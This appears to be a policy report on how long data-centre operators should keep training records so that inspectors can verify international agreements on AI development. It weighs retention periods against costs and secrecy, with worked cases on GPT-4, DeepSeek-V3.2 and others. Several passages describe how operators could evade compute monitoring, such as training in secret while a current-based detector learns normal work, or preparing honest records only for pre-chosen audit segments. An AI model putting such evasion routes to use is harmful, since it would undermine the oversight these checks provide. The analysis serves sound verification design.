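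*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests storing sensitive data for only a short time, "perhaps days", especially when checks find no discrepancies. The suggestion concerns training data and users' prompts, which may include medical records or classified intelligence. The timing of inspections helps to explain how this fits with retention periods of many months. Storing data for days is workable if inspectors check it almost as soon as it exists, but not if they arrive months later and want to re-run part of the training.

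Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes a system in which devices on the network cables record all the work the chips do. The inspector receives only signed hashes, while the operator stores the readable evidence "for as long as needed". The inspector can later demand a random part of that evidence for checking in a sealed environment. The system would continuously monitor the perimeter, the cabling and everyone who enters the data centre, while inspectors would check the seals and other components only occasionally, in random samples. This is a mixed arrangement of the kind described above, and someone would still have to decide how many months "as long as needed" means.

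Companies could report more often than inspectors could visit. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) suggests that developers publish how they used their compute every two weeks and have an outside auditor verify the figures. Each company would keep a database of all its chip-hours, showing who ran each workload, when, and on what type of chip. Entries for inference would also show whether the output was later used in training, which would help inspectors find the reinforcement learning attempts and synthetic data behind a model.

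Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, during which companies would have strong reasons to cheat, but argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's compute, the company could still hide a large run. For a company with 100,000 H100s running at 40% of full speed, 6% of a year's compute is about 7.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice what Meta used to pretrain Llama 3.1 405B. The reports would be more useful for showing how a company divides its compute than for ruling out a single secret run.

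Sensors could also raise an alarm while a violation is happening. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a coil outside the chip to record 23.4 hours of the electric current drawn by a GPU while it was idle, training or running inference. Software that had learned the pattern of permitted work (idling and inference) then looked for anything else. It detected all 188 episodes in which training was hidden among inference, with a median delay of 3 seconds.

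The software also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, separate monitors on 10,000 GPUs would raise about 27,000 a day, although a rate based on a single alarm is very uncertain. More seriously, an operator can keep the software from detecting later training by secretly training a model while the software is learning what normal work looks like. Even with a reliable alarm, inspectors would know only when to look, and would still need records from that time to find out what the chips had been training.

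### Cost

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimates that keeping the text a model processes in storage for a month costs on the order of 0.01% as much as processing it. The estimate uses a 2024 price of $90 for a two-terabyte drive and $2 per hour for an H100. With the same inputs, storing the text for a year would cost about 0.2% as much as processing it.

Intermediate weights take up much more space, but storing them is still cheap compared with training. If a developer saved 1,000 copies of a model during training, at 5 terabytes each, storing them all would cost $225,000 at the same drive price. Llama 3.1 405B's 30.84 million chip-hours would cost about $62 million at $2 each, so the drives would add roughly 0.4%. Backups, electricity and higher drive prices would raise the figure, but probably not enough to make a year's retention unaffordable.

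*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as deployable now, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Shavit estimates that 232 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips a year, could catch runs of 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world, assuming 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. With 7-day snapshots, the number of inspectors would rise to about 440. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had about 280 active inspectors in 2021.

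The remaining overhead comes from checking, which includes re-running segments of training. Shavit thinks developers would accept a 1% overhead much more readily than a 20% one, and Cankaya aims for less than 10% and ideally less than 1%. Retention rules affect this overhead only indirectly. Inspectors can check a few records at random if they know the old ones will still exist, but have to check more of them straight away if they expect them to disappear.

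### Secrecy

Developers have good reason to worry that records will reveal their data and methods. Hashes and sealed clusters can limit what an inspector sees. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* recommends that the parties agree on a narrow set of claims to check and keep weights, training data and customer data private. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot system that checks claims by repeating computations.

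None of this protects the originals, which the operator has to keep for the whole retention period. A thief who breaks in after ten months can steal ten months of records instead of one. A blanket retention rule would also conflict with some customers' contracts, under which an AI company stores none of their data.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests several remedies. Large customers could keep their own logs and hand them over when asked. The operator could encrypt the data and store it in a secure building in the data owner's country. Or the inspector could pick a random sample from a list of hashes, without seeing the underlying data, and let the operator delete the rest of the data.

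Sampling could also work for training records if the operator keeps the complete registry of chip-hours. The inspector needs the whole registry to calculate the total, but can test its accuracy on a small share of the underlying data. For each segment to be re-run, the developer would have to keep the weights at the start and end and all the data in between. The inspector should choose the segments only after the developer has committed to the hashes. Otherwise, the developer could prepare honest records for those segments alone.

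Cryptography may eventually let inspectors check a computation without seeing the data. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system that lets a company commit to a model and then prove that this model produced a given response. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

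For now, cryptographic proofs require a lot of compute. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times. A company that limited this overhead to 1% of its inference compute could prove only about one response in 7,000 to 9,500. FlashProve also covers inference, whereas a training history consists largely of weight updates. Shavit judged in 2023 that cryptographic proofs couldn't efficiently handle long sequences of such updates.

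### Feasibility

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that the vast majority of the verification approaches it reviews need years of research before they are ready. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of that work warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state. In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026), the forum user David (in Somerville) thinks a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better verification tools would let the data centres reopen.

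The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives a more optimistic assessment of simple measurements. It lists the amount of compute, and how that compute is divided between training and inference, among the things inspectors could verify now or soon. These views are compatible if they apply to inspections of different parties. A regulator checking a domestic company can demand access to buildings and staff and can punish false records, whereas an inspector checking a rival state has to assume that the government may help to forge them.

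Giving inspectors greater access can also make up for missing technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras if governments let them in. *Verification for International AI Governance* argues that early research and policy work would reduce the cost and security concerns of later agreements.

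Older chips are harder to bring into the system. Operators owned hundreds of thousands of AI chips in 2023, and Shavit warned that many lacked the security features his scheme needs and might be impossible to upgrade. The firmware also can't easily distinguish training from other heavy computation such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt at first. Cankaya's design avoids changing the chips by attaching monitoring devices to the cables between them, but guards and cameras would have to protect those devices from tampering.

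## Calculating the shortest retention period

The retention period is a sum of intervals, so it is easy to calculate once the intervals and models are chosen.

### The procedure

1. Fix the definition of a training history. Here it runs from the first training step of the earliest reused weights to the last update before release. Write down what this leaves out, such as experiments and the training of teacher models, so that nobody later assumes the period covers them.
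2. Choose the models the rule must cover. Decide whether they include runs on public research computers, models built on another company's base, and models that developers never release. Give every operator the same period, because several companies could pool their chips for one run, a risk Shavit raises. The operator that deletes its records first would leave a hole in the history.
3. Estimate the training span in calendar days. Include pretraining, post-training, pauses, and any time a base model sat unused before the developer built on it.
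4. If a release prompts the inspection, add the release gap. Check which event the source counts from.
5. Add the inspection delay or, for scheduled visits, the interval between them. If inspectors copy all the records at every visit, skip steps 3 and 4 and add the interval to the collection time.
6. Add a margin for error.
7. Test the result against known cases. If the rule loses part of a history, either lengthen the period or state openly that the rule does not cover models of that kind.

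### Five worked cases

The cases all assume an inspection delay of 3 months, visits every 3 months, and half a month to copy the records.

The fast release is GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released on 23 April 2026, about a month after pretraining reportedly ended. Enterprise DNA (2026) also dates the end of pretraining to 24 March, but it relies on the same story in The Information as the other reports, so it adds no independent evidence. OpenAI hasn't published a start date, so the table assumes that pretraining took 3 months, about as long as Grok 3's training.

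*Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) gives GPT-4's training time as 90 to 100 days, based on estimates in Epoch AI's database. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* rates its estimate of GPT-4's compute as low-precision and bases it on the hardware and training time, so it isn't an independent check on the training time. GPT-4 was released 218 days, or about 7 months, after pretraining ended.

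At least 397 days (13 months) passed between the first step of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining and the release of DeepSeek-V3.2, a later model in the same family.

The fourth case is a stress test that no known model matches. It has 8.6 months of pretraining, 3 months of post-training and a 7-month hold after the last update. The post-training figure is rounded up from the limit of just under 12 weeks for Composer 2. The hold is longer than the gap between GPT-4's last update and its release, because GPT-4's 7 months included post-training.

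The last case is a model without a release date. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that charts published by Anthropic include three unreleased internal models, dated August, September and November 2026. The November model scores well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. OpenAI also has an unreleased model, which *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) plots separately from its released ones. The table uses Anthropic's August model and assumes that a 4-month training span ended on 1 August.

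In the table, M marks figures measured from a developer's own chip-hours and dates, R marks figures reported by the press or estimated by outsiders, and A marks assumptions. All results are in months.

| Case | First training step to release | Release prompts inspection | Fixed visits, no copies | Copies at every visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3 (A) + 1 (R) = 4 | 7 | 7 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4 | 3 (R) + 7 (R) = 10 | 13 | 13 | 3.5 |
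| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13 (M) | 16 | 16 | 3.5 |
| Run at the economic limit | 8.6 (A) + 3 (A) + 7 (A) = 18.6 | 21.6 | 14.6 | 3.5 |
| Anthropic's August model | 4 (A) + 4 so far (R) | 11 if released on 5 December, and rising | 7 | 3.5 |

GPT-5.5's result is a minimum, because pretraining may have ended well before the news story. The crawler dates suggest that pretraining ended at most 143 days before release. If it ended that early, the retention period would be almost 11 months.

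Rounding makes GPT-4's result of 13 months slightly too short. Its first record would be 399 to 409 days old when the inspector arrived, but 13 months is about 396 days, so a 13-month rule would lose the records from the first 3 to 13 days of pretraining. It is safer to do the whole calculation in days and round up at the end.

Scheduled visits seem to save nothing in the first three cases because outsiders don't know when the last update took place, so the table counts all the time before release as training. If GPT-4's post-training took 3 months, its training span was 6 months and scheduled visits would need only 9 months of records. A regulator that got the date of the last update from developers could set a shorter period.

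If a model's release triggers the inspection, the shortest retention period for the August model isn't fixed. It grows by a month for each month Anthropic holds the model, and if the model is never released, the inspection never happens. Inspections on a fixed schedule would require 7 months of records, however long Anthropic holds the model.

### Testing four possible rules

The next table tests four retention periods against the same cases.

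| Rule | Release prompts inspection | Fixed visits, no copies | Copies at every visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | Loses all five | Loses all five | Loses about 2 weeks of records between visits |
| 1 year | Loses GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3.2 and the run at the limit; loses the August model if released after 1 January 2027 | Loses DeepSeek-V3.2 and the run at the limit, and possibly GPT-4 | Loses none |
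| 2 years | Loses only the August model, if released after 1 January 2028 | Loses none | Loses none |
| 3 years | Loses only the August model, if released after 1 January 2029 | Loses none | Loses none |

The 90-day rule fails when a release prompts the inspection. The 3-month delay takes up the whole retention period, so the system has deleted all records from before the release by the time the inspector arrives. Copying the records at every visit nearly works, and it would work if inspectors came monthly, because they would then need only about 46 days of records.

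A one-year retention period would not cover 34 to 44 days of GPT-4's pretraining, more than a third of the total. For V3.2, it would not cover any of the original V3 pretraining. For the run at the economic limit, it would not cover any of pretraining or the first month of post-training. A regulator that looked only at fast releases such as GPT-5.5 would not notice any of these problems.

The one-year rule would preserve more of a model's records if operators had to suspend automatic deletion on the day of its release. Records would then no longer be lost during the inspection delay, even if inspectors worked no faster. GPT-4's first record was 308 to 318 days old at release, so its full history would be kept under a one-year rule. V3.2's first record was 397 days old, so the first month of its history would still be lost.

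A two-year retention period covers every released model in the table, with 8 months to spare for V3.2. The run at the limit has only 2.4 months to spare. Pauses at the rate OpenAI had in the summer and autumn of 2026 would add about 75 days to a nine-month pretraining run, which would use up that margin.

The third year of retention mostly covers development histories that nobody has documented yet. It would also let Anthropic delay releasing the August model for another year before an inspector lost access to any of its training records.

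### Which inputs matter most

An extra month in any input adds exactly a month to the result, so the most uncertain inputs matter most. The next table starts from the 21.6-month result for the run at the economic limit and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Starting value, months | Range tried, months | Resulting period, months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 8.6 | 1.8–14.2 | 14.8–27.2 |
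| Time a base model sits unused | 0 | 0–12 | 21.6–33.6 |
| Release gap | 7 | 0.9–12 | 15.5–26.6 |
| Post-training | 3 | 0.3–9.7 | 18.9–28.3 |
| Inspection delay | 3 | 0–6 | 18.6–24.6 |
| Pauses | 0 | 0–2.5 | 21.6–24.1 |

The pretraining range runs from DeepSeek-V3's 54 days to the top of Epoch AI's interval for the economic limit. The post-training range runs from Olmo 3's nine days to the 296 calendar days of OpenAI Five, a video-game system. The low value for the release gap is 28 days, the maximum suggested by GPT-6 Astra's training-data summary. The year-long hold and the year that a base model sits unused are assumptions.

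Each high value in the table is enough on its own to take the total past 24 months, though the one for pauses only just does. A three-year rule covers any one of them. If all six inputs reached their high values in the same model, the period would have to be about 56 months, but no known model comes close to that combination.

The width of the pretraining range comes largely from uncertainty about algorithmic progress. Epoch AI gives an interval of 2 to 6 times a year for algorithmic progress and 1.25 to 1.47 times a year for hardware progress. Varying only algorithmic progress across its interval moves the economic limit between 5.7 and 12.1 months, while varying only hardware progress moves it between 8.1 and 9.1 months. Better data on chip prices would therefore do little to narrow the range.

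Recent progress suggests that the limit may now be shorter. Cotra and Denain examine OpenAI's figures for how well its models, before post-training, predict unseen text from the company's codebase. Since early 2026, the prediction error has been falling about seven times faster than it did from 2022 to 2025. If better methods caused the change, long runs have become less attractive. But developers can also reduce the error by using more compute, so this isn't enough evidence to justify a shorter retention period.

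Faster computers shorten the retention period less than one might expect. Lee calculates that one Microsoft data centre in Atlanta can do 23 training runs of GPT-4's size each month. If it did them one after another, each would take about 1.3 days. A developer that trained GPT-4 that quickly but waited as long as OpenAI did to release it would still need just over 10 months of records.

The inspection delay is the only input in the table that a regulator controls directly, but copying records at every visit would remove the need to estimate the other inputs.

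### Common mistakes

A median is the wrong figure to use because half the runs are longer. Among the eight models with known chip counts or published training times in the earlier table of pretraining durations, the median is just under 2 months, while the longest run, Salamandra 40B, was expected to take about 7 months. A median can also stay the same while the longest runs get longer. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* found no relationship between a run's year and its length on average, but the longest run of each year tended to get longer. Part of that increase may be because the data include many more runs from 2019–2022 than from earlier years.

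When a system counts the retention period from the creation of each record, it is also a mistake to treat release day as the start. A one-year rule would then give inspectors less than a year after release to act on pretraining records. For GPT-4, the system would have begun deleting those records only 47 to 57 days after release. For V3.2, it would have begun about a month before release.

Ignoring the base model can produce an even larger error. An analyst who treated V3.2 as an update to V3.1 might start counting at V3.1's release, on 21 August 2025. With the 3-month inspection delay, the retention period would then be a little over 6 months instead of 16. The records from those 6 months would look complete, because they would include everything DeepSeek did to turn V3.1 into V3.2.

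Sevilla and colleagues concluded that notable training runs would probably not exceed four years at the current rate of hardware progress, but only for developers trying to get the most compute per dollar. Because this limit is economic rather than physical, a rule that relies on it should name the developers to which it applies.

Counting overlapping intervals separately makes the retention period too long. Buck and Anders measure GPT-4's 7-month gap before release from the end of pretraining, so it already includes post-training. Adding another 3 months for post-training would give a total of 16 months instead of 13. This mistake only keeps logs longer than necessary. Leaving out a stage is worse, because the earliest months of the log would be deleted too soon.

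### Choosing the margin

A regulator can shorten a retention period later but cannot recover deleted records, which favors a generous margin. But a longer period increases storage costs and the risk of theft, both of which depend on the kind of record.

Simple usage records cost almost nothing to store. If 100,000 chips each produced a one-kilobyte entry every hour, a year of entries would take up about 880 gigabytes. Three years of entries would fit on two 2-terabyte drives, which would cost $180 at the 2024 price of $90 each, not counting backups.

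Suppose a developer trained a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B every 78 days, without a break, and saved 1,000 copies of the weights from each run, at 5 terabytes a copy. The drives needed to keep each copy for one year would cost about $1.1 million, and the drives needed to keep each copy for three years would cost $3.2 million. The developer would spend about $290 million a year on compute at $2 per chip-hour, so the two extra years of storage would cost less than 1% of one year's compute bill. The cost of storing weights is therefore a weak argument for choosing one year over three.

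Secrecy is a stronger argument for a shorter period, though the extra records kept under a longer period are the oldest, and some of their value will have faded. If algorithms improve threefold each year, a two-year-old training method needs about nine times as much compute as a current one to reach the same ability, so a leading rival would gain little from stealing it. A developer further behind could still learn from it. Private data and customers' prompts can remain sensitive for much longer, and the weights of a model that is good at hacking can still be used to cause harm years later.

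Different records should therefore have different retention periods. An operator could keep chip-hour entries and fingerprints for three years, and complete transcripts for two. In the third year, an inspector could still add up the compute and check whether a new model started from a particular set of old weights, but could no longer re-run parts of the original training. That loss would matter less if an inspector had already checked the transcript. The operator would have to keep the transcript longer for weights that a developer was still building on.

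Finding large runs before they finish would also reduce the need for a long margin. Shavit suggests that inspectors set the detection threshold at a fraction of the legal limit and check chips on a rolling basis. At a steady pace, an 8.6-month run reaches a quarter of its compute after about two months. An inspector who found it then could order the operator to keep everything from that point on, and the earliest records would be only about two months old. Early detection depends on regular access to the chips. A run that starts from old weights could also have an earlier history that the log no longer covers.
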